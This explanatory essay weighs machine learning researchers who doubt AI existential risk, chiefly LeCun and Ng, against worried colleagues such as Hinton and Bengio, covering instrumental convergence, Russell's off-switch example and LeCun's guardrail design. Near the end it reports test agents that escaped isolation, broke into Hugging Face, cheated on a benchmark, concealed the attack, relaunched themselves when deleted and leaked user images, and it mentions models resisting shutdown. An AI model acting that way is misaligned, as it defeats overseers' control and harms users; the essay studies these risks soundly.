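# Machine learning researchers who doubt that AI is an existential risk, and how to weigh them against colleagues who fear it

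## What is the convergence claim, and why do skeptics matter to it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently deprives humanity of control over its future. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is, even at the top of the field. Three computer scientists shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the research behind modern AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn that AI could end humanity, while the third, Yann LeCun, thinks this fear is misplaced.

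Much of the worry is about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Developers train an AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully inspect what the training produced. A system that pursues a goal also works out intermediate steps, and some of these, such as staying switched on or gaining access to more computers, help with almost any goal. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, might therefore resist correction as an obstacle to its goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that human extinction could plausibly follow, either because the AI acts to stop people building competitors or as a side effect of goals that don't include human survival.

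Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and charitable movement that seeks to do the most good. Its donors and members have long funded and staffed work on AI risk, which has drawn criticism. A writer for The Logic, a Canadian business publication, attributed the headlines about AI risk to a "coordinated and well-funded global effort" by people who share a set of ideas. One piece of evidence was that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had given significant sums to both the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the two best-known open letters on AI risk of 2023. If such critics are right, a warning signed by many people may be little more informative than a warning signed by one.

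### The claim in print

The convergence claim, a reply to that suspicion, is that AI existential risk is credible because experts outside EA reached the same view independently. Few people state it outright. In most published versions, people cite the experts' agreement but either don't say it was reached independently or mean independence from something other than EA.

The clearest version comes from AISafety.info, a volunteer-run website that explains AI risk to newcomers. *Experts are highly concerned* first lists the heads of AI companies who have called the technology dangerous. It then concedes that it makes sense to hear from people with less of a conflict of interest, and cites three academics "who are not selling anything", Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. It presents them as independent of commercial interests and does not mention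 EA.

In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came closer to the wording of the claim when he wrote that Hinton "has converged on his own to a very similar place". But he was referring to a call for scientists to work together on controlling AI, which a person could support without expecting anyone to die. Others assert only that the worry is widespread. Scher and colleagues write of a "broad consensus in the field", and Matuschak, in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, calls it "not a niche fear". Sandle (2026), covering a recent survey of AI researchers in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners".

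These weaker statements are enough to answer someone who calls worry about AI a fringe idea, because a few eminent scientists who share the worry show that it isn't. The convergence claim is stronger because it treats those scientists' agreement as evidence that the danger is real.

Writers on this subject most often cite the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, which also included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the group as a "historic coalition" of AI experts with philosophers, economists, physicists and others.

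The Statement has two weaknesses as evidence of convergence. It gives no probability, time horizon or mechanism, so a scientist who put the risk at 1% and one who put it at 50% could both sign in good conscience. It also leaves out people who read it and declined to sign. The organisers were open that they wanted, in part, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the severe risks seriously, and a list made for that purpose cannot show how many disagreed.

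### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio give the claim its best support because both changed their minds in public and gave reasons from their own field. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak more freely. According to Fortune (2023), he had recently revised his view of how well the systems he had studied all his life could reason. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) describes Bengio as the most cited scientist alive. In April 2023, in remarks that Matuschak collected, he said he had signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development because of an "unexpected acceleration" in the technology, and that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier.

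Hinton's present argument is about subgoals. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example he gave in September 2026, in which an AI is told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that getting rid of people is the best method. A really smart one would realise that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton does not find this very reassuring, because today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal they are given, and a system much smarter than its makers would often take control simply to get things done.

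In BNN Bloomberg's *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), Bengio stresses that AI agents, programs that take actions on their own, may become able to break through companies' security and persuade people to act against their own interests. In the longer term, he says, AI might no longer need people to get things done in the physical world.

Bengio and Hinton have both put numbers on the danger. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes Bengio's numbers. Hinton's appear in several sources. AISafety.info gives an older pair. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports what he told CNN in August 2026, and a Chinese news report, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (凤凰网, 2026), relays his BBC interview from the following month.

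| Who and when | Stated probability | Outcome | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | around 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | none given |
| Hinton, 2024 | more than 50% as his own view; 10–20% after allowing for people who disagree | existential threat | none given |
| Hinton, 12 August 2026 | 10–20% | existential catastrophe | none given |
| Hinton, 9 September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable", in substance | AI kills all humans | about ten years |
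| Bengio, 15 September 2026 | no number | destruction of humanity, as "one extreme" | "longer-term" |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because "catastrophic" can include outcomes far short of extinction and only one row has a deadline. Hinton also warns against relying on his figures. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". On the BBC he repeated that nobody knows how to produce a sensible estimate, though he thought it would be silly to put the chance as low as 1%. He was firmer that the danger is getting closer. He used to expect it in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or sooner.

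### The outsiders who disagree

After listing worried academics, AISafety.info briefly acknowledges that many others disagree, including LeCun and Andrew Ng, then says that worry about AI is now mainstream. This disagreement deserves more attention in assessing the convergence claim, because the skeptics also have no ties to EA.

Scribner reports that LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers any estimate a wild guess but rates an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and has taught machine learning to a very large online audience, answered the Statement within about a week. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), he wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see "any meaningful risk" of extinction. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute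 who studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines, thinks the case for extinction risk lacks evidence.

Skeptics must be counted because agreement among outsiders, meaning researchers with no ties to EA, is evidence only relative to how many outsiders studied the question. Suppose ten eminent outsiders study it and four come away alarmed. A writer who lists only the alarmed has four impressive names. The list would be the same if forty had studied it and thirty-six had been unpersuaded. Machine learning has many thousands of researchers, and in a field that size some distinguished people would come to fear AI even if the fear were groundless, and some would dismiss it even if it were well founded.

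Limiting the claim to people who have "looked at" the subject can make it stronger or weaker. A researcher who dismisses the subject in an interview without having read the arguments adds little to the skeptical side. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to study the danger closely. AISafety.info cites a survey in which alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of existential disaster from systems that fail to do so. Hardly anyone who thought the chance negligible would choose that career, so the figure is weak evidence of what an uncommitted expert would conclude.

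Some of the most alarmed writers do count the dissenters. On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the split between the two worried Turing laureates and the dismissive one with the Manhattan Project, where they estimate that about 100 of 100 scientists would have agreed that global nuclear war risked catastrophe. They take the split as a sign that AI is an immature field whose experts do not understand what they are building. That may well be right, but it is a different argument from the convergence claim. If the experts understand so little, agreement among some of them is weaker evidence too, and the case for concern has to rest on the reasons they give.

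### Independent of what?

Two experts are independent to the extent that, once you know the truth, one's opinion does not help you predict the other's. "Independent of EA" is vaguer, and the convergence claim conflates three kinds of independence: from EA money, from EA people and ideas, and from the other experts being counted.

Money is the easiest influence to check. Hinton had a university chair and a post at Google, so he didn't need a charity's grant. Bengio now has more of a stake, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, and its purpose depends on the danger being real. In September 2026 LawZero received $300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. That isn't EA money, and it came years after Bengio first raised the alarm, so it cannot explain why he did.

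It is hard to trace where an expert's ideas came from. Hinton's judgement that AI systems reason better than he once believed is plainly his own, but the argument that capable machines could become dangerous has a longer history. His carbon dioxide example has the same structure as the paper clip problem in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which many effective altruists read. In both, a machine pursues a harmless goal at humanity's expense. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) presents Bostrom's version of the fear of dangerous subgoals, then Bengio's. An expert's careful test of a borrowed argument is worth something, but two experts who test the same argument have not reached its conclusion independently, and if it has a flaw, both may have missed it.

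An outsider most needs each expert's opinion to be independent of the others', but writers discuss independence least. Hinton's private estimate of the risk was above 50%, and he lowered it to 10–20% because other people thought the risk was lower. Anyone who counts both his lowered estimate and those people's opinions has counted those people twice. Hinton and Bengio are also long-standing colleagues who helped build the same field. Still, their closeness did not force agreement, since LeCun belonged to the same small circle and came to the opposite conclusion.

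### September 2026

Until recently this was mostly an argument among specialists. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Then on 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

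Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered the current risks low. Over the next two days, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former Google DeepMind researcher added their own warnings. In his BBC interview the same week, Hinton found 10% reasonable, about the same as Hubinger's estimate.

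The warnings carry some weight, since several of these people criticised their own employers and one gave up his job. They are weaker evidence for the convergence claim. Hubinger works on the danger for a living, and most of the others were answering Coxon or Hubinger directly, so their posts are poor evidence of independent opinions. If Coxon had heard the same fears in private, as he says, the beliefs were older than the thread, but that would not show that colleagues in the same few companies had formed them independently.

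On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an immediate slowdown in AI development, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Four days later Hinton addressed a closed briefing for senators, and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures.

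## What is Yann LeCun's case against existential risk?

LeCun is the best-known skeptic and one of the firmest. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (1 October 2026) reported that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline's "zero concerns" comes from his answer about that year's rogue-agent incidents, which he blames on bad system design.

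Eleven days later, in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction and rejected calls from Amodei and Altman for slower development. He argued that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, as reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He also said developers can adjust large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting neural networks behind today's chatbots and agents, so that they don't give dangerous answers. Because AI improves gradually across many fields, he argued, an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

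Those remarks combine several arguments that he has made for years, and some could be wrong even if others are right. Two are about control. He argues that intelligence brings no urge to dominate, and that engineers can build machines that have to respect fixed limits. His doubts about LLMs are about when and how human-level AI will be built. If an LLM reached human-level intelligence next year, he would have been wrong about LLMs, but nobody would have shown that the machine wanted power. Proof that intelligent machines tend to resist shutdown also wouldn't show that anyone is close to building one.

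### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Zador and LeCun (2019) made the first argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an essay for Scientific American. Tony Zador is a neuroscientist, and the argument is biological. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it to pursue a goal, but it does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals the goal of survival. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors gain rank, so people tend to associate it with dominance. AI never went through natural selection and did not need a survival instinct.

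The essay's evidence comes from other clever animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups with no clear hierarchy. In both species the males do the fighting, which suggests to Zador and LeCun that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This is a good answer to the films. But researchers who fear loss of control mostly rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that steps such as staying switched on help with almost any goal. A machine with a goal and the ability to plan could take such steps without any instinct for them.

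Stuart Russell made this objection in a Facebook thread about the essay. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. He described a toy problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p when it leaves the button alone and 1 when it presses it. Pressing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even though nobody programmed in fear, hatred or ambition.

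Zador doubted that attacking people would be a robot's best plan. People retaliate, and a robot too powerful for retaliation to matter would have many gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent. Zador's point makes killing seem a less natural result of a misjudged goal, but it gives little reason to worry less about permanently losing control.

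LeCun accepted Russell's logic but thought the set-up absurd. It would matter, he wrote, only if people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared this to building cars without brakes, and listed several protections:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on.
- Designers would put safeguards into the objective from the start.
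- They would also keep a way to add new terms when the machine behaved badly.
- Any machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person.
- A second AI, designed only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Russell's toy problem shows the limits of a safeguard. Suppose the robot now receives a penalty, h, for pressing the button. It gains by pressing only if p is greater than h, so a large penalty solves the problem of the button. But the robot could also lock the door, hide the switch or talk the person into leaving, and each of these would need a penalty too. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to write down one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

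The other protections have gaps as well. Unlike an errand, making as much money as possible on the stock market has no end point. Adding terms later works only if people can still change the machine's objective, and a machine pursuing its current objective has a reason to stop them. The second AI would also need a well-chosen objective. LeCun likened it to a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems, but that comparison describes what it should do, not how to make sure that it does.

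LeCun and Russell drew different lessons from Facebook, where LeCun then worked. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped maximising clicks when the side effects became clear, which he saw as an ordinary case of people fixing a problem after it emerged. Russell thought the episode proved his own point, because skilled engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, but its ranking software could not foresee the correction and act to stop it. They disagree mainly about whether people could still correct a system that can.

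Bengio, who was moderating, thought everything depended on whether people could make a machine's objectives match their values. He was hopeful but not certain that they could. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not. He also worried that more capable agents can more easily exploit a flawed objective, do more damage when they do, and leave people less time to react. LeCun answered that equally powerful AI could set the objectives, much as some training methods use one neural network to judge another's output. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge doesn't work.

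Since then, the question has become partly empirical. Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) summarises a talk in which Bengio said that advanced models had tried to resist shutdown in controlled experiments. Such experiments can show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. Bengio told the World Economic Forum (2026) that AI systems have goals that nobody gave them, and compared training one to raising a baby tiger without knowing how the adult will behave.

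LeCun has himself described how a machine that never evolved could acquire human drives. In a February 2026 post, which the blog page *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces, he called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. Those people evolved and have survival instincts, and the 2019 essay doesn't consider that an AI might pick up such behaviour by imitating them. His milder remarks in Seoul are consistent with the February post only if today's LLMs are too weak for the flaw to matter much, which seems to be his view.

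### Why he thinks LLMs will fall short

In a July 2025 conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said that LLMs have little or no ability to understand the physical world, keep lasting memories, reason or plan. An LLM writes its answer roughly a word at a time and does the same amount of computation for each piece, whether the question is easy or hard. A person thinks longer about a hard problem and tries out scenarios mentally. Text also provides relatively little information. By LeCun's estimate, a four-year-old has taken in as much data through vision as the largest LLMs have from all the public text on the internet.

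He wants to build AI around a world model instead. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) defines this as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the system might take. An AI with a good world model could test a plan before acting on it. A world model can be trained to predict what happens next in a video, but no system can predict every pixel. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore turns the video into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable detail, and then predicts the next description. He compares this to the gas laws, which relate a gas's pressure to its temperature without tracking individual molecules.

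He also regards the lack of a world model as a safety problem. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he warned in April that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without doing so "might be dangerous".

The strength of his criticism of LLMs depends partly on what counts as an LLM. He conceded to James Manyika, a Google executive, that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second neural network to choose among them. He called this a very primitive form of search and said that such systems are no longer pure LLMs. He told Thompson that whatever does reach human-level intelligence won't deserve to be called an LLM. His prediction could therefore be technically correct even if products built around LLMs became as capable as the people using them. In Seoul he said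 that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That's a big exception, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software.

Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, that would only delay the danger, since he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, and in 2025 he thought this might happen within a decade. His research might even make Russell's problem more pressing. A system has no reason to prevent a shutdown it cannot foresee, but an accurate world model could let it foresee the shutdown and plan to avoid it.

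If LeCun is wrong that LLMs can't reach human-level intelligence, his other arguments could still be true, but his argument about guardrails would lose much of its practical value. He proposes guardrails for a different kind of AI, and they would offer no protection from an LLM-based system that reached human-level intelligence first.

### The guardrail design

LeCun and Bengio agree that LLMs are unsafe but disagree about whether safe AI should have goals. Bengio wants to build "scientist AI", which would predict and explain without favouring any outcome. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) records him telling a Davos panel that it could act as a guardrail against AI systems that develop unwanted sub-goals. LeCun replied in his February post that nothing useful can work without an objective. He would give AI systems goals and build them so that they can do nothing except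 pursue those goals within set limits.

The design comes from LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that sketches an AI with six modules. Applied to Russell's coffee robot, it would work roughly like this:

1. The configurator takes the task, bringing coffee to the next room, and prepares the other modules for it.
2. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, including where the cup, the door and any people are.
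3. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
4. The world model predicts the states that would follow from them.
5. The cost module gives the predicted states a score, which LeCun calls energy. Lower is better.
6. The actor changes its proposal to reduce the total score, and repeats this until it has found the best plan it can.
7. The robot carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again. Short-term memory stores the states and their costs throughout.

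The robot's behaviour depends above all on the cost module, which adds two numbers:

energy = intrinsic cost + critic's estimate

The intrinsic cost measures immediate "discomfort", such as damage or a low battery, and the designers set it permanently. The critic learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost. Guardrails would go into the intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists breaking a hard-coded behavioural constraint among the things that would raise it.

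Suppose the short route to the next room passes close to a toddler. The module might score it at 2 for time and 50 for danger, a total of 52. A longer route scores 3 for time and 0 for danger, so the robot takes the longer route. It could do this even if nobody had trained it on toddlers and hot drinks. This is an advantage over LLMs, which developers correct largely by training them on examples of good answers. As LeCun told Manyika, there are always unusual questions that the examples don't cover.

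But the robot avoids an outcome only if its world model predicts it and its cost module scores it as harmful. If the module simply adds up its costs, a large enough gain elsewhere can also outweigh any finite penalty. LeCun writes that the system "must" obey its guardrails, which requires limits that no gain can outweigh, and somebody still has to define them.

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motivations, doubts that anyone yet knows how. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) takes the architecture seriously and shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what advanced AI will look like. But he criticizes what goes into the intrinsic cost, for which LeCun's paper mentions hunger, pain and curiosity as possible drives. An AI that wants to avoid a flat battery, and reasons that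 people might decline to recharge it, has a motive to secure its own power supply. Byrnes argues that removing those drives wouldn't be enough, because curiosity may be essential to learning and even a wish to design better solar cells gives a system some reason to seek control.

The paper also proposes kinder drives, such as finding human joy rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Byrnes describes how engineers might build these. People would score video frames according to whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a neural network to reproduce those scores, then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost module. An AI could then earn a high score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they thank it continually. It might also find that the network wrongly gives high scores to video with certain strange textures.

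These examples are odd because the actor searches for whatever plan gets the best score, so it will tend to find plans that the module scores wrongly. The critic can make similar errors, because it has to judge situations unlike any it has learned from. Machine learning has no general remedy for this kind of error, so Byrnes expects such an AI to end up with strange and unpredictable motives.

Byrnes had to reconstruct the kindness mechanism from a few phrases, so he has criticised one version of the plan but has not shown that every version fails. He thinks a solution exists in principle, since something in the human brain makes most people care about others. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might help. LeCun told Thompson that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though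 not infeasible. The two men therefore disagree less than LeCun's public confidence suggests, since both consider the problem open. But LeCun treats it as one engineering task among many, while Byrnes thinks researchers should halt the rest of the programme until they have solved it.

The design is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's own reply to Russell. In 2019 he insisted that people must be able to update a machine's objectives whenever bad effects emerge. His 2022 paper, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, requires the intrinsic cost to be closed to learning and to "external modifications", so that the system cannot drift towards bad behaviour. Both rules are sensible, since a machine could weaken a safeguard that it can alter, while the designers' mistakes would remain in a safeguard that nobody can alter. The configurator can adjust the intrinsic cost to some extent, and engineers could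 replace the module while the machine was off, but only if the machine allowed them to switch it off.

Even a successful design wouldn't protect anyone from developers who didn't use it. In the 2019 debate, Bengio asked how anyone could guarantee that no person would unleash a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. LeCun had thought it implausible that people would leave out the safeguards. He now says that AI companies ran their agents inside "horribly designed" containment, which suggests that some people do leave them out.

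### Gradual progress and the jetliner comparison

LeCun argues that engineers will have time to work on the unsolved problems. He told Thompson that human-level AI won't be a single event, and that researchers will first build something about as intelligent as a rat or a cat and learn to make it safe before they go further. He thinks an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up. Air travel became that safe because engineers spent decades refining aircraft and their engines, and he expects the same of AI.

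Gradual progress would help, since weak systems can reveal design faults while the damage is still small. It helps less with faults that appear only in stronger systems. A robot as intelligent as a rat won't discover that it can deceive its operators, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about a successor that could. Aircraft engineers don't face this problem. Metal fatigue can surprise them, but no part of an aeroplane searches for flaws in the safety specification, as the actor in LeCun's design in effect would.

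The analogy also compares the risk of a single flight with the risk from AI as a whole. If each AI system had a one in ten million chance of failing dangerously, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such failure across ten million systems would be about 63%. Such odds are tolerable in aviation because a crash kills a limited number of people and investigators learn from the wreckage. LeCun noted in 2019 that early jetliners lost wings. The same process of correction should work for most AI failures, and few would come close to threatening humanity. But if a failure ended human control, nobody would be able to correct the next model.

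Thompson also objected that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries, while AI has hardly any rules. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already needs testing and government approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small. In Seoul he said the comparison with jets holds only if proper safety standards are in place.

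## What is Andrew Ng's case against existential risk?

Ng asks how any machine could kill everyone, and he thinks nobody has given him a good answer. His case differs from LeCun's, which is mainly about what kind of machine people will build.

He has held this view since at least February 2015, when he said in an interview, reproduced in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on them yet. He pointed out that translation programs had processed nearly every text available in both English and Chinese, yet still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was more worried about job losses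 than about AI turning evil.

The Mars comparison is about timing, so it gets weaker as AI improves. Stuart Russell answered that people are already planning the trip to this Mars and haven't considered what they will breathe when they arrive. Ng still thinks human-level AI is a long way off. In December 2025 he said that developers do so much of the training by hand that today's methods can't reach that level by themselves, according to NBC News' *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*. This argument also weakens as companies automate the work.

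On 17 September 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings are "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng also accused the industry of stoking fears of catastrophe to win publicity and shape regulation.

That accusation is about motives, but Ng also claims that nobody has described a concrete path to extinction, and that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than AI models. Only the claim about a path bears directly on whether AI could kill everyone. Someone could believe the danger is real and still oppose rules on models, or think it is imaginary but that the people warning of it are sincere.

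### "It could happen"

In his June 2023 letter *Existential Risk?*, Ng promised to talk to people who feared extinction and report back. He did so that October in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. The people he spoke to worried that someone might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI might wipe people out inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. Ng found their arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove it wouldn't, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't bring aliens to destroy us.

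Ng has a point that warnings of extinction are vague. Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk," we need to clarify how it could happen* reports that senators twice asked Sam Altman for his worst-case scenario in May 2023. Altman eventually replied that the technology could cause significant harm to the world, which doesn't explain how it could cause extinction.

The best reply to the demand for a detailed path is that people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't say which move will lose the game, but can be fairly sure of losing. This reply works only for someone who already accepts that AI will be much more capable than people and will work against them, so the argument should be about those two assumptions. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that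 works on AI risk, tried to defend them at the Senate forum where Ng spoke in December 2023. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) argues that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI.

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Ng compared AI's advice on making a bioweapon to its advice on winning an Olympic medal. The advice may be sound, but the hard part is carrying it out. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies have far more money than terrorists and would start producing cures quickly and cheaply first. That warning might come late, though, because a new drug, unlike a weapon, has to be safe and pass years of trials.

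### One in ten million

Ng's Senate statement also gives a numerical estimate and shows how he reached it, which is rare on either side of the debate. He proposed listing the steps a catastrophe would require, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying the results. His example was an AI takeover that causes human extinction within 100 years.

| Step | Ng's estimate | His reason |
|---|---|---|
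| A top AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | under 0.1% | Today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm |
| Other leading AI systems don't identify it and raise the alarm or stop it | under 1% | Companies, universities and society are getting better at identifying AI risks |
| The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone | under 1% | It would probably have to make Earth uninhabitable, and safeguards protect the tools for that, such as nuclear weapons |

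Multiplying the three gives 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in 10 million. At that rate, Ng added, the expected wait for AI to cause human extinction would be about a billion years.

He called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, including the assumption that the rogue AI would be one of the top systems. He wanted government agencies to do the job more rigorously. But he also said he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small", so his case depends less on the exact figure than on whether the true risk is close to it.

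Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If a top AI system has gone rogue, its developers have missed something important, and rivals who use similar data and training methods may well have missed it too. The chance that the other systems fail to help could therefore be far above 1%. If the rogue system then gets past all of them, it is probably very capable, which raises the third number as well. Someone who put the steps at 10%, 50% and 20% would get 1%, which is 100,000 times Ng's figure. Those numbers are only an illustration, but nothing in his statement rules them out.

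A very small estimate also depends heavily on the reasoning being right. If there is a 1% chance that Ng has badly misjudged the steps, and the risk is 1% in that case, that possibility alone adds one in 10,000 to the risk, which is a thousand times his estimate.

The calculation leaves out other routes to extinction, whose probabilities would have to be added, as well as outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Ng objected to high estimates by citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He argued that people overestimate the likelihood of disasters they can easily picture, and that AI scientists could do the same. That is a fair reason to distrust high guesses, but it doesn't support his low ones.

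### Which fears does he accept?

Every Halloween, The Batch devotes an issue to fears about AI. In the introduction to *Halloween 2026* (2026), Ng wrote that "our community has real problems to solve", and that people have long used fear-mongering to get publicity or influence investors and politicians. In the unsigned articles that follow, The Batch takes several current fears seriously, beginning with rogue agents.

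Its main example is July's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark in which they must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they found they could leave each other messages in folder names. Around 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned each other work. About 700 broke into Hugging Face, gained administrator access and built programs that relaunched themselves when deleted.

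The Batch treats the agents' attack on Hugging Face as a real failure but denies that they were conspiring against humanity. They were trying to pass a test. Most already had the right answers by cheating, and they continued the attack to learn how to hide it. The newsletter recommends isolated test environments, credentials that expire quickly and better monitoring, but rejects a pause in AI development. OpenAI said that monitors that follow a model's reasoning would have flagged the breach more than a day ahead, but it hadn't used them on these tests.

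This supports Ng's belief that ordinary engineering could prevent many such failures, but it raises a problem for the first step of his Senate estimate. He thought AI systems unlikely to go rogue because they already know what people want, yet The Batch reports that the agents recognised the intrusion as out of bounds and unethical and went ahead anyway. They also sought access and resisted deletion in pursuit of a trivial goal, much as Russell's coffee robot would. None of this shows that an AI would adopt a goal that involves killing everyone, which Ng's first step also requires. The Batch also notes that a skilled human could have found the flaws the agents used.

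The issue also treats privacy as a serious concern. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The company couldn't notify the people affected because the agents had removed the account information.

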